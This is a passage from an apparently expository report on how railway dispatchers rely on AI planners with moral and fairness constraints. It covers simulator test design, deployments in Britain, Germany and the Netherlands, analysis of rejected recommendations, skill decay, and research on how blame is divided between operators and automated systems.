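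Because these dilemmas have no agreed answer, the experiments can show that participants deferred to the AI, but not that they relied on it too much. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a dispatcher has to deal with the delay and so may have good reason to think harder than somebody moving a slider. But a busy dispatcher may check a recommendation only for obvious faults, and an explanation about protecting passengers from heat would pass that check even if the air conditioning had since been fixed.

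These results imply that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a count of the recommendations operators accept when a planner is tested. The wrong recommendations in the test also have to look sensible, because operators who catch absurd errors may still accept the plausible ones a real planner would produce.

### What professionals have tested

Evidence from professionals better reflects control-room work but is less relevant to the moral question. Dutch traffic and network controllers took part in a simulation of automatic train operation, in which software drives the trains. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) found that their workload rose because the information from the new system did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures.

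A moral constraint could add work in the same way, for example if the air conditioning reports appear on a separate screen. The extra work would also make a test harder to interpret. The air traffic controllers at Shannon accepted more advice in heavy traffic, so if a constraint made dispatchers busier, they might accept more recommendations without trusting the planner more. A test should measure workload alongside acceptance, on the equipment that dispatchers will use.

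*Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) describes simulations of ASTRA, a tool that forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes to aircraft height, speed or direction. The participants were controllers, their supervisors and traffic flow staff. Railway simulations should also include supervisors if dispatchers will need their approval for an override, because a supervisor who always agrees is another source of over-reliance.

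Someone has to decide which recommendations are wrong before anyone can count them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to judge whether an AI agent controls traffic well. The researchers adapted the basic course for trainee controllers into a "Machine Basic Training" for software. They argue that people must take part in the assessment because good practice is hard to quantify. Their trials assess the software, not how operators rely on it. Railway instructors could assess a dispatching planner in a similar way, by marking its recommendations before any dispatcher sees them.

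AI4REALNET, a European project that covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic, plans to test operators and AI together. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI recovers. The project also has procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience while people work with the AI's recommendations on a shared platform. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns will produce the results.

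The official report gives no results from operators so far, so the protocols are useful only as a source of methods for now. In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026) was still testing its code and planned to combine the components in April at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. The simulated failures would be especially useful to a railway because they could produce believable errors in the planner's data without anyone having to invent each one.

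One AI4REALNET tool needs more caution. It estimates an operator's stress and mental performance from the heart's electrical signals. Its developers hope that operators will trust and accept a system more if it adapts to them. The tool could be valuable for measuring workload during a test if it proves accurate, but higher acceptance is a questionable goal for the reason the 200 recommendations illustrate.

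Computer experiments cannot show how constraints change operators' trust and reliance. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), in *Governed negotiation*, simulated train dispatching and found that efficiency fell steadily as fairness increased. They state that their evidence includes no user studies and no measured effects on the people involved. A railway could use such a simulation to choose a fairness setting worth testing, but it would still have to find out what dispatchers do with the resulting plans.

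### A test before the planner goes live

The following design is based on argument and on the gaps in the experiments above. The participants should be dispatchers who will use the planner, tested after their usual training. They should work at the pace of real operations while handling telephone calls and other trains.

The railway needs three versions of the planner: one without the moral constraint, one that obeys the constraint without mentioning it, and one that obeys the constraint and displays it. Comparing the first two shows how the constraint changes the plans and how dispatchers react to plans that look odd. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of displaying the constraint. If the railway tested only the first and third, it could not tell whether reliance changed because the plans were better or because the displayed text reassured dispatchers.

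Instructors should agree on the right response to every case before the test and use the same answers for all three versions. Otherwise, the planner without the constraint would get credit for saving four minutes by making passengers ill. For the version that displays the constraint, the cases might include these:

| Case | At the junction | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint is right and cheap | Sending the hot express first adds one minute of delay | Accept |
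| The constraint is right but costly | Sending the hot express first adds twenty minutes of delay | Accept |
| The constraint misfires | The planner favours the express, but a technician has repaired its air conditioning | Reject |
| The constraint fails to apply | The driver has reported the failure by radio, nobody has entered it, and the planner holds the express | Reject |
| Error unrelated to the constraint | The planner sends the freight train first without knowing that its engine is failing | Reject |
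| Nothing unusual | Neither train has a problem and the plan is sound | Accept |

The cases where the rule hurts punctuality test whether dispatchers will still follow it, and the misfires test whether they follow it when it no longer protects anyone. The unrelated errors are easy to leave out, but they test whether the rule makes dispatchers trust the planner on matters the rule doesn't cover. A dispatcher who has seen the planner protect passengers from heat may come to think it is careful in general and stop asking about engine problems.

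Dispatchers must have a way to catch each wrong recommendation. In the misfire, they should be able to confirm the repair by calling the driver or see how old the failure report is. Without such evidence, researchers can't assess dispatchers' judgment from whether they accept the plan.

Dispatchers should have the same override rights in the simulator as they will have in service. Suppose the planner's heat rule forbids the freight train from going first, and only a supervisor can lift the rule. A dispatcher may realise that the rule has misfired but accept the plan because the supervisor is not answering. Researchers can interview the dispatcher briefly afterwards and record whether they believed the rule was wrong. A dispatcher who noticed the error but could not reach the supervisor needs a faster approval process, whereas one who missed it needs a better display.

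Tests should record indecision separately. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded 47 people from their analysis because they did not decide in time. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of opinions, but at a junction both trains wait while the dispatcher hesitates. If showing the constraint makes dispatchers read for longer, the test should count the minutes lost.

The number of wrong recommendations is the hardest thing to get right. A test needs nearly 100 in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40 to 60 per cent. It needs more if the same people tend to make the same mistakes. Twelve dispatchers who each see eight wrong recommendations would provide 96. If one recommendation in five is wrong and a new one arrives every three minutes, that takes each dispatcher two hours per version. But dispatchers who see an error every quarter of an hour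 will soon expect errors and check more carefully than they would at work. If one in twenty is wrong, the test is more realistic but takes each dispatcher eight hours per version.

A railway could compromise by starting with a long run of sound recommendations, so that habits can form, and then introducing the errors. It should vary the order of the versions between dispatchers and disguise any repeated cases, as the researchers did at Shannon.

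The questionnaire should have separate questions about the planner's ability and its moral reliability, since people in the drone experiment rated the AI high on one and low on the other. If displaying the heat rule raises only the moral score, and dispatchers accept as many recommendations as before, the display has improved their opinion of the planner without changing how much they rely on it.

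Finally, managers should set the pass mark before they see any results. They might decide that the display fails if dispatchers accept clearly more misfires with it than without it, however much overall acceptance rises. If it fails, the railway could put the age of the air conditioning report at the start of the displayed line, where a hurried dispatcher will see it, and run the misfire cases again. Failure would not justify removing the heat rule, which protects passengers whether or not the screen shows it.

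## Running constrained planners in railway control rooms

A planner can pass every simulator test and still go unused in a control room, where the dispatcher may be too busy on the telephone to look at a second screen. Railways in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have introduced three kinds of software to working staff. The British software sets routes automatically, and the German software recommends train orders. The Dutch trial simulated trains that accelerate and brake automatically while a driver supervises.

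The evidence on these systems comes from professionals at work or in a simulator, and from the people who built the German planner. That planner has to treat train companies equally, but none of the three systems follows a rule about harm, such as a limit on how long a hot express train can be held. The advice below on interpreting rejections and keeping up skills is based on argument rather than evidence.

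### Britain: software that acts first

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) is British software that sets train routes from the timetable without showing its next choice. It uses its own rules to decide which late train goes first. A signaller who disagrees can set another route before ARS acts, disable ARS on that stretch of track, or switch it off altogether. Signallers often force or limit its decisions but rarely switch it off, except in extreme disruption.

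Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. All of them had used ARS for at least five years. An observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16–73% |
| Not working on signalling | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
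| Communicating | 8% | under 1–21% |

Nine per cent of a session is about eight minutes. A typical intervention took about eight seconds, so the average signaller probably intervened around 60 times, or once every minute and a half. No signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least on similar work. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was.

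This analysis involved only 13 people. The researchers tested 19 questionnaire statements against three kinds of activity. About three of those 57 comparisons would look significant by chance. Nine looked significant, so chance probably does not explain them all, although answers to similar statements tend to rise and fall together.

Understanding ARS could lead signallers to intervene less, because they can tell when it will choose well. Intervening less could also help them understand ARS, because they see what it does. A signaller who always sets the route first never finds out what ARS would have chosen. Intervening is not a fixed habit either, since one signaller intervened at very different rates on two days when the same workstation was running smoothly.

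All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well in disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but only one chose not to use it during a session. They seem to have treated it as a useful assistant for routine work, which left them with the least help during disruption, when their workload was highest.

A heat rule would be most important when hot weather has disrupted the timetable and air conditioning is failing. If a railway added the rule to software like ARS, the signaller would see a route appear for the express without knowing that the rule caused it. The statement about understanding why ARS makes its decisions already scored lowest of the statements about understanding the system. Showing the next route and the constraint behind it a few minutes early would give the signaller time to check with the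 driver.

The study appeared in 2018, so its figures reflect the software and screens of that time. A British control centre that has since changed its planning tools would need to count interventions again before relying on those figures.

### Germany: a planner that recommends

DB InfraGO runs most of Germany's railway network. It belongs to Deutsche Bahn, whose trains compete with other companies' trains for space on the tracks. DB InfraGO's planner, ADA-PMB, recommends changes to the order of trains, the tracks they use and where they pass each other. Pilot projects began on Berlin's urban railway in 2020 and later spread to lines that mix freight, local and long-distance trains.

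*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes software that takes a snapshot of the trains and tracks in its area and lists the possible routes and speeds for each train. The software then looks for the plan with the least total delay at the trains' stops, taking into account each train's priority. Its constraints cover running times, required stops, the order of trains and other technical conditions for safe operation.

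The solver has 60 seconds. As it searches, it keeps the best plan found so far and a lower bound, which is the weighted delay it has proved no plan can go below. The software turns the best plan into recommendations only if the gap between the two is 10 per cent or less. For example, if the best plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay and the lower bound is 92, the gap is 8 per cent and the dispatcher gets recommendations. If the lower bound is 85, the gap is 15 per cent and the dispatcher gets no new recommendations from that run.

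Zieger and Richta give an example target of at least 90 per cent of runs in the busiest period finishing within this time limit. The runs that fail would probably include many of the worst conflicts, because these are the hardest to solve. An empty window could then mean either that there is no conflict or that the solver ran out of time.

The duty not to discriminate shaped the choice of method. Zieger and Richta rejected a planner based purely on machine learning because it is hard to explain why it chose a plan or prove that the plan is the best one. They also had doubts about simple rules that settle conflicts between two trains one at a time, because these can create further conflicts and the overall result is hard to evaluate. Mathematical optimisation considers the whole area at once, and the gap gives DB InfraGO a figure it can show to others.

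Machine learning still has a small part. It predicts speeds for some trains, which the solver receives as hints about where to search first. The solver can ignore these hints, so a bad one cannot make a forbidden plan permissible.

However, the 10 per cent gap limits total delay but not how that delay is divided between companies. A plan with 100 minutes of delay, mostly for one company, could pass, and so could a plan with 105 minutes, mostly for its competitor. The hints may partly determine which plan the solver reaches within a minute. A railway therefore still has to compare how companies fare over months, as the researchers at Doncaster did.

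Richta told a conference in November 2025 that ADA-PMB treats all train companies equally and that the federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, rigorously checks for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains. Railway Gazette International (2025) reported the talk but not what the regulator measures, so the claim that the checks are rigorous comes from DB InfraGO, the company the regulator supervises.

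Human dispatching also has a fairness problem. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a report on making German trains more reliable, says that some decisions by dispatching staff seem opaque and cause distrust, especially among train companies. It recommends that DB InfraGO tell the affected companies the planner's rules and the resulting decisions, and that the regulator monitor the wider roll-out.

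The same report describes a component that would let train companies submit their own proposals to the planner. A large company with a well-staffed control centre could make many more proposals than a small one. The regulator would have good reason to check whether that changes who gets delayed.

### Telephone calls and unused recommendations

During the pilots, ADA-PMB's recommendations appeared in a separate window beside the main control system. To use one, a dispatcher had to read it, find the trains on the main screen, decide whether the advice made sense and then telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations went unused as a result, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts. Dispatchers therefore missed good advice when they most needed it, regardless of their opinion of it.

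The planner's acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Slides by Richta (2025), who heads DB InfraGO's work on algorithms for operations, cover recommendations near Frankfurt about which train should merge first onto a shared track. Staff followed 7,183 and did not follow 3,048, an acceptance rate of about 70 per cent.

The slides do not show how DB InfraGO determined whether a dispatcher had followed a recommendation. If it compared the advice with the order in which the trains ran, the 70 per cent includes cases where the dispatcher chose the same order without looking at the window. The other 30 per cent may include both recommendations that dispatchers deliberately rejected and ones they had no time to decide on.

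The slides also estimate that trains gained an average of 100 seconds against their timetable when they ran as recommended. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn gives 100 seconds as the maximum gain in the pilots, not the average. The estimate did not come from an experiment that assigned recommendations at random. Dispatchers may have followed the recommendations more often in easy situations, in which case some of the gain would have happened anyway.

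DB InfraGO intends to replace the telephone calls. In the planned design, a warning symbol appears on the main screen where two trains conflict. The dispatcher clicks on the symbol, sees the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. An accepted recommendation goes to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The two need to talk only when they disagree.

In November 2025 Richta expected the recommendations to appear on dispatching screens by December 2026. In March 2026 Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn set a deadline of early 2027, with a wider roll-out in stages from then on. Both dates are plans and do not show that the link works. Railway Gazette International gives the end of 2027 as the date for the full system, which includes automatic messages to signallers. Many German dispatchers will therefore probably still be phoning signallers next year.

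The calls have some value, though, because a signaller who hears "express first" may mention that a track worker has just asked for ten minutes on the line. That information is lost if the signaller can only press a "reject" button and can't attach a reason.

Parts of the line from Munich to Lindau have no separate dispatcher. The signaller receives the recommendation, decides, checks the movement is safe and sets the route. The interlocking still blocks conflicting routes, but no second person considers whether the order of trains is sensible or fair. A railway that puts constraints into a planner for such lines should review a larger share of the decisions made there.

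### The Netherlands: two jobs that no longer fitted

The Dutch trial, described in the March 2026 report from Europe's Rail, took seven days and involved 26 professionals. Each day's team had a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. Traffic controllers set routes, as signallers do, and network controllers reroute, replan and cancel trains over a wider area.

The teams worked on a simulated line through Schiphol Airport. In one scenario, trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the other, a police incident held a train at the airport and a set of points failed elsewhere. Each team handled both scenarios first with ordinary trains, then with automatic ones. Staff rated their workload from 1 to 7.

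| | Late trains: ordinary | Late trains: automatic | Disruption: ordinary | Disruption: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The increase was statistically significant for the late trains but not for the disruption.

The extra work came from the way Dutch staff handle delays. When a train runs late today, the traffic controller changes when the system sets its route, but not the planned times. An automatic train drives according to the planned times, so someone has to change the plan itself. In the simulation, that task moved to the network controller. The traffic management system did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions, so staff had to work out the changes themselves.

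Even the units of time did not match. Dutch controllers plan in minutes, while drivers and automatic trains work in seconds.

The order of the sessions should have made the automatic trains look better, because staff were handling scenarios they had already seen, which they said made the work easier. But they may have been tired by the afternoon, the simulator had faults, and only five of the 13 traffic controllers already knew the area. The system was also unfinished. The researchers rated the technology at level 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness, but guessed it was only at level 3 on a similar scale for how well it suited the people in traffic control.

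Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day. Traffic and network controllers did not find the current arrangement acceptable for real operations. Drivers wanted to see when the software was going to brake, because they expected to be blamed for its errors.

According to Europe's Rail, the railway can either adapt the software to the existing jobs or redefine the jobs to suit the software. A team that adds a constraint to a planner has the same choice and should make it before the planner goes live. For the hot express, somebody has to record that the air conditioning has failed, change the order of trains, tell the train company and clear the record after a repair. If nobody is responsible for clearing the record, the planner will keep protecting the train after it has been repaired.

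The report also draws on earlier research and expert opinion to list wider risks of automation, including boredom, over-reliance, loss of skills, and confusion about whether the person or the software is in control. Most of this material concerns train drivers, so control rooms can use it to identify risks to watch for, but not to predict how often they will occur.

### Reading a month of rejections

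Once the planner is in service, staff can use its records to find where a constraint is causing trouble. In a hypothetical month, dispatchers received 1,000 recommendations, and the fairness constraint changed the plan for 100 of them.

| | Recommendations | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by the fairness constraint | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All others | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

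The fairness constraint accounts for a tenth of the recommendations but a third of the rejections, a difference much too large to be chance. A manager who looks only at the overall rejection rate of 15 per cent might miss this and think the rate is healthy.

It is tempting to conclude that dispatchers object to the constraint, but they could be rejecting its plans for at least four reasons:

- **Bad data.** Somebody recorded a freight train under the wrong company, so the planner is favouring a company that needs no help.
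- **Local knowledge.** The freight train's driver has telephoned to say that the engine is losing power, and the planner has no way to take this into account.
- **A poor explanation.** The screen shows only "freight first", so a fair plan looks like a mistake.
- **A disputed rule.** The dispatcher understands the constraint and thinks it is wrong, perhaps because it costs passengers too much delay.

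To separate these causes, an analyst first corrects the data, adds whatever the dispatcher knew at the time and runs the planner again. If the recommendation changes, the cause was bad data or local knowledge, and the analyst can see which correction changed it. The analyst must leave out anything learned later, because the dispatcher could not have used it.

If the recommendation stays the same, several dispatchers who were not on duty review the case, with access to the constraint, the running balance between the companies and the plan the system would produce without the constraint. They explain in their own words what the constraint is for, then accept or reject the recommended plan. If they accept it, the original explanation probably did not tell the dispatcher enough. If they understand the constraint and still reject the plan, they disagree with the constraint itself.

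Suppose the first step changes 20 of the 50 rejected recommendations, 14 because of wrong records and six because of local knowledge. The other dispatchers accept 21 of the remaining 30 and reject nine, so the rule itself is in dispute in only those nine cases. A manager who had weakened the constraint after seeing the 50 per cent rejection rate would have left the 14 wrong records in place.

Who should act depends on the cause. Whoever maintains the records can correct the company listed for a train, and the developers can add a field for engine trouble or improve the explanation. Only the infrastructure manager should change the fairness rule, after consulting the train companies.

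Bad data can also make dispatchers distrust recommendations that did not depend on it. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, warns that people often expect too much of an AI system at first and lose all trust in it after one mistake. The British signallers were more discriminating and kept using ARS in normal running, although they thought it poor in disruption. But they had years of experience with it, and dispatchers in their first month with a new planner may be less forgiving. This is a good reason to correct wrong records quickly and tell dispatchers about it.

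The railway should record recommendations that expire while the dispatcher is on the telephone separately from rejections. Software like ARS makes no recommendations, so the railway would have to log the route that the software would have set whenever a signaller acted first.

The comparison between the two groups can also be misleading. The fairness constraint changes a plan only when companies compete for the same track, which happens more often in heavy traffic. The changed plans also usually add some delay. A better comparison would use other recommendations from the same junctions and times of day that add about as much delay.

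ADA-PMB lets dispatchers give a thumbs up or thumbs down anonymously. Anonymity probably makes them more honest, but it stops the analyst from asking them what they knew. A railway could store the traffic situation and a short reason for the rating without the dispatcher's name. The analyst would still need to check the reason, because a dispatcher who doesn't know that a train is listed under the wrong company may well blame the rule.

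Accepted plans need checking too. If 14 of the 50 rejected plans relied on wrong records, some of the 50 accepted plans probably did as well, and the dispatchers missed it. An analyst who studies only rejected plans will not find those errors.

Dispatchers can also undo the constraint by rejecting plans. In this month the planner produced 100 plans that would have protected a disadvantaged company, and dispatchers rejected 50 of them. The planner could pass every check for bias while the company's trains kept waiting. A regulator assessing whether dispatching is fair should therefore compare the planner's recommendations with the order in which the trains ran.

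### Practising without the planner

Dispatchers who mostly accept recommendations get less practice at making their own plans. Their planning skills may decline without anyone noticing until the planner fails or cannot handle a disruption. Europe's Rail lists this loss of skill as a risk, and drivers in the Dutch simulation expected it to happen to them, but neither source measured it in dispatchers.

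The British figures suggest that the risk varies greatly from person to person. A signaller who intervenes for 9 per cent of the time gets plenty of practice, but the one who intervened least did so for less than a minute of a 90-minute session. If ARS handles a broken-down train badly, that signaller has to take over a difficult situation after doing very little by hand.

Richta recommends that railways consider whether they need a fallback that works without AI and staff qualified to use it. The number of staff matters as well as their skill. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn hopes that software such as ADA-PMB will help DB InfraGO manage with a reasonable number of dispatchers. If a railway plans its shifts on the assumption that the planner is working, it may have too few people when the planner fails.

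A constrained planner can also weaken dispatchers' skill at checking for hot trains. Once they are used to the planner handling these trains, they may stop asking drivers about the air conditioning. When the planner fails, the heat rule is no longer applied unless somebody remembers to do it by hand.

A simulator exercise can prepare dispatchers for a planner failure. For example, the planner stops at five o'clock on a hot afternoon, when the air conditioning has failed on three trains. Using a printed copy of the rules and a list of the affected trains, the dispatcher has to keep each one within its heat limit while deciding the order of trains at the junction. The railway should also decide beforehand which constraints dispatchers may drop during a failure. They can usually drop fairness between companies, but not the heat limit.

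Dispatchers can also practise planning in live service. In quiet periods, the screen could hide a recommendation for half a minute while the dispatcher chooses an order, and then show what the planner would have done. This also records disagreement better than an acceptance rate does, because the dispatcher chooses before seeing the advice.

Switching the planner off for whole shifts would give dispatchers more realistic practice, but real passengers would face longer delays. If a railway does this, alerts about hot trains should stay on. Testing each dispatcher in a simulator without the planner once or twice a year would show whether their own plans are getting worse, and the railway could then schedule more practice for those who need it.

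Operators can also forget how to use the automation. Europe's Rail points out that this may happen to drivers trained for automatic trains if they mostly drive by hand because few such trains are available. During a staged roll-out, a dispatcher may work with the planner on one line for a week, then without it on another for a month. A short refresher before returning to the planner should cover any constraints that have changed in the meantime.

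## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

When a plan harms somebody, people who ask who was responsible may mean who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who is legally liable, or who deserves the blame. These can be different people. A railway that treats the four questions as one may discipline a dispatcher for a choice somebody else made months earlier.

In the experiments on blame described here, lay people judged invented cases, and the two court cases concern cars. None of these cases involved a dispatcher using a planner, so the advice for railways is based on argument.

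### A nine-minute wait

Suppose trains from two companies approach a junction at 17:40. Company B has had more than its share of delay this month, so the planner's fairness constraint favours its train. The planner recommends sending that train first, which would hold Company A's train at a red signal for nine minutes. A passenger on Company A's train is having a stroke, and an ambulance is waiting at the next station. The conductor told Company A's control centre at 17:31, but nobody there told the dispatcher. The dispatcher has 40 seconds to decide and accepts the recommendation. The passenger survives but has lasting brain damage.

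Lawyers commonly decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. If the planner would have sent Company A's train first without the fairness constraint, the constraint was a cause of the wait. The dispatcher's acceptance and the control centre's silence were causes too. Medical evidence is needed to decide whether the wait caused the brain damage, because the stroke may have done its harm before the train stopped.

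Who could have prevented the outcome depends on who had the information, time and power to act. The control centre had the information and nine minutes to telephone. The dispatcher could have rejected the plan but had no reason to. The team that wrote the constraint had months to add an exception for medical emergencies.

Legal liability varies by country. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claimant in American negligence law generally has to show a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. The planner cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the passenger would more likely sue the infrastructure manager or Company A than the dispatcher. Individuals can still be prosecuted, as happened after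 the Bad Aibling collision.

People assign blame without applying any of these tests. The passenger's family and reporters will hear that a dispatcher pressed "accept", and the dispatcher's name may be the only one in the log.

If the train driver had radioed the dispatcher at 17:38, the causes of the wait would have been much the same, but the dispatcher could have prevented it, and accepting the plan might well have been negligent.

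### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be held morally and legally responsible despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room staff thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct gauge of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble. Early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission said the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except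 for human failures", although it also called for better control room design.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American coverage focused on the pilots.

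Elish interprets accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States, and does not measure how often the wrong party is blamed. In one of the paper's examples, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators, after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story broke. Blame is therefore most likely to fall on an operator when the operator visibly did something and the public accident is only days old. A railway can reduce that risk by not naming a cause in its first statement.

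Defenders of individual responsibility reply that operators with real authority should answer for how they use it. The dispatcher at Bad Aibling, who was distracted by a phone game, had such authority. If every mistake is blamed on "the system", dispatchers have less reason to check a plan. Elish accepts that holding people to account is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. The two sides disagree mainly about when an operator has real authority.

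*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) cites the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. That ability includes skill and the opportunity to act in time. A "reject" button does not give an operator this ability by itself. The dispatcher in the invented case could press the button, but would have had to guess that somebody on board was ill.

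The principle must also cover people who reduce their own ability to prevent harm. Their responsibility goes back to the moment they did so. For example, being absorbed in a game makes a dispatcher less able to prevent a collision but hardly excuses the dispatcher. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives one dispatcher the work of two is responsible for the warnings that dispatcher misses.

### How people divide blame

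When an operator accepts a bad plan, the planner has made a mistake and a person has failed to correct it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested that situation with cars in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Americans read about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was supposed to step in when necessary, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or not. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

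People held a car less responsible for a mistake when it had a human backup on board. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, a fully automated car scored 75.6, while a car that made the same mistake with a human backup scored 59.5.

However, the gap between human and machine varied a lot. It was about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 in a study that used realistic newspaper articles. In the largest study, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was under 3. The gap was in the same direction in all five studies, but a gap as small as the one in the largest study is little help in predicting how a particular jury would decide.

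Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less for a crash the driver had little ability to avoid. Their 250 participants read about a partly automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over, and the driver failed to avoid a crash. Some drivers had been paying attention, while others had been using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones and shifted none of the blame to the manufacturer.

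That could be defensible if distraction is itself a fault. But participants blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news, and people's minds wander easily when they supervise automation for a long time. A dispatcher who has accepted two hundred sound plans in a row is similarly prone to losing focus.

Later work found the same tendency outside driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people judged a two-member team at a bank. The team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing showed which member was at fault. People gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the second study, people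 saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, which may explain the difference. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis in advance.

Even judgments about causes may depend on whether a human or an AI made the decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI, so that each gave the same instruction or made the same decision. In one story, the AI tells the human to make money and the human decides to hack banks. The results fit earlier findings that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision. Participants in the drone game also held the human expert more responsible than the AI.

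### Where the machine's share goes

Some people blame an AI system even though a court can't hold it responsible. Nguyen and colleagues studied who people blame instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault between a victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person using it, and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

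Three participants started with the same division of responsibility, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but finished with three different divisions.

| What happened to the AI's 15 per cent | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it went to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
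| The victim and user took it all, and more | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In the middle row, each new share is

100 × old share ÷ (100 − the AI's share),

so the deployer's is 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47 per cent.

Some blame "leaked" to the victim or user in 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, assuming that the deployer should take all the blame for its system. The figure is 27 per cent if we assume instead that the remaining shares should grow in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, because it is natural to scale up the remaining shares when one option is removed.

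The user in these stories was separate from the company that deployed the AI, whereas a dispatcher works for the infrastructure manager. The employer may therefore pay the same amount whether the planner or the dispatcher is blamed, but a dispatcher who is blamed can lose their job. Victims are worse off when blame shifts to them, because many courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the blame and some then refuse it altogether.

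### The risk of disagreeing

An operator who expects blame can try to avoid it by accepting whatever the planner recommends. Studies of radiologists, who already work with AI advice, suggest that this would be rational.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 lay people judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The mistake was the same in each version of the case, but participants judged it more harshly when the radiologist had overruled an AI that found the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient in that version, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and 56 per cent when no AI was involved.

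When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced support for the patient over the radiologist from a half to a third. A railway should therefore record how often its planner is wrong, both to improve the planner and to show a court what an operator could reasonably have expected.

How the operator checked also mattered. In a second experiment by much the same team, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent found the care inadequate when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked once before the warning and again after it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading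 would help when the AI misses the problem, which is closer to the dispatcher's case.

Letting dispatchers choose the order of trains before they see the AI's recommendation helps them keep up their skills. It might also protect them in court, provided the log records both their choice and the recommendation. But it takes longer, so a railway that required it at a busy junction would delay trains to protect its staff from lawsuits.

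### Uber and Tesla in court

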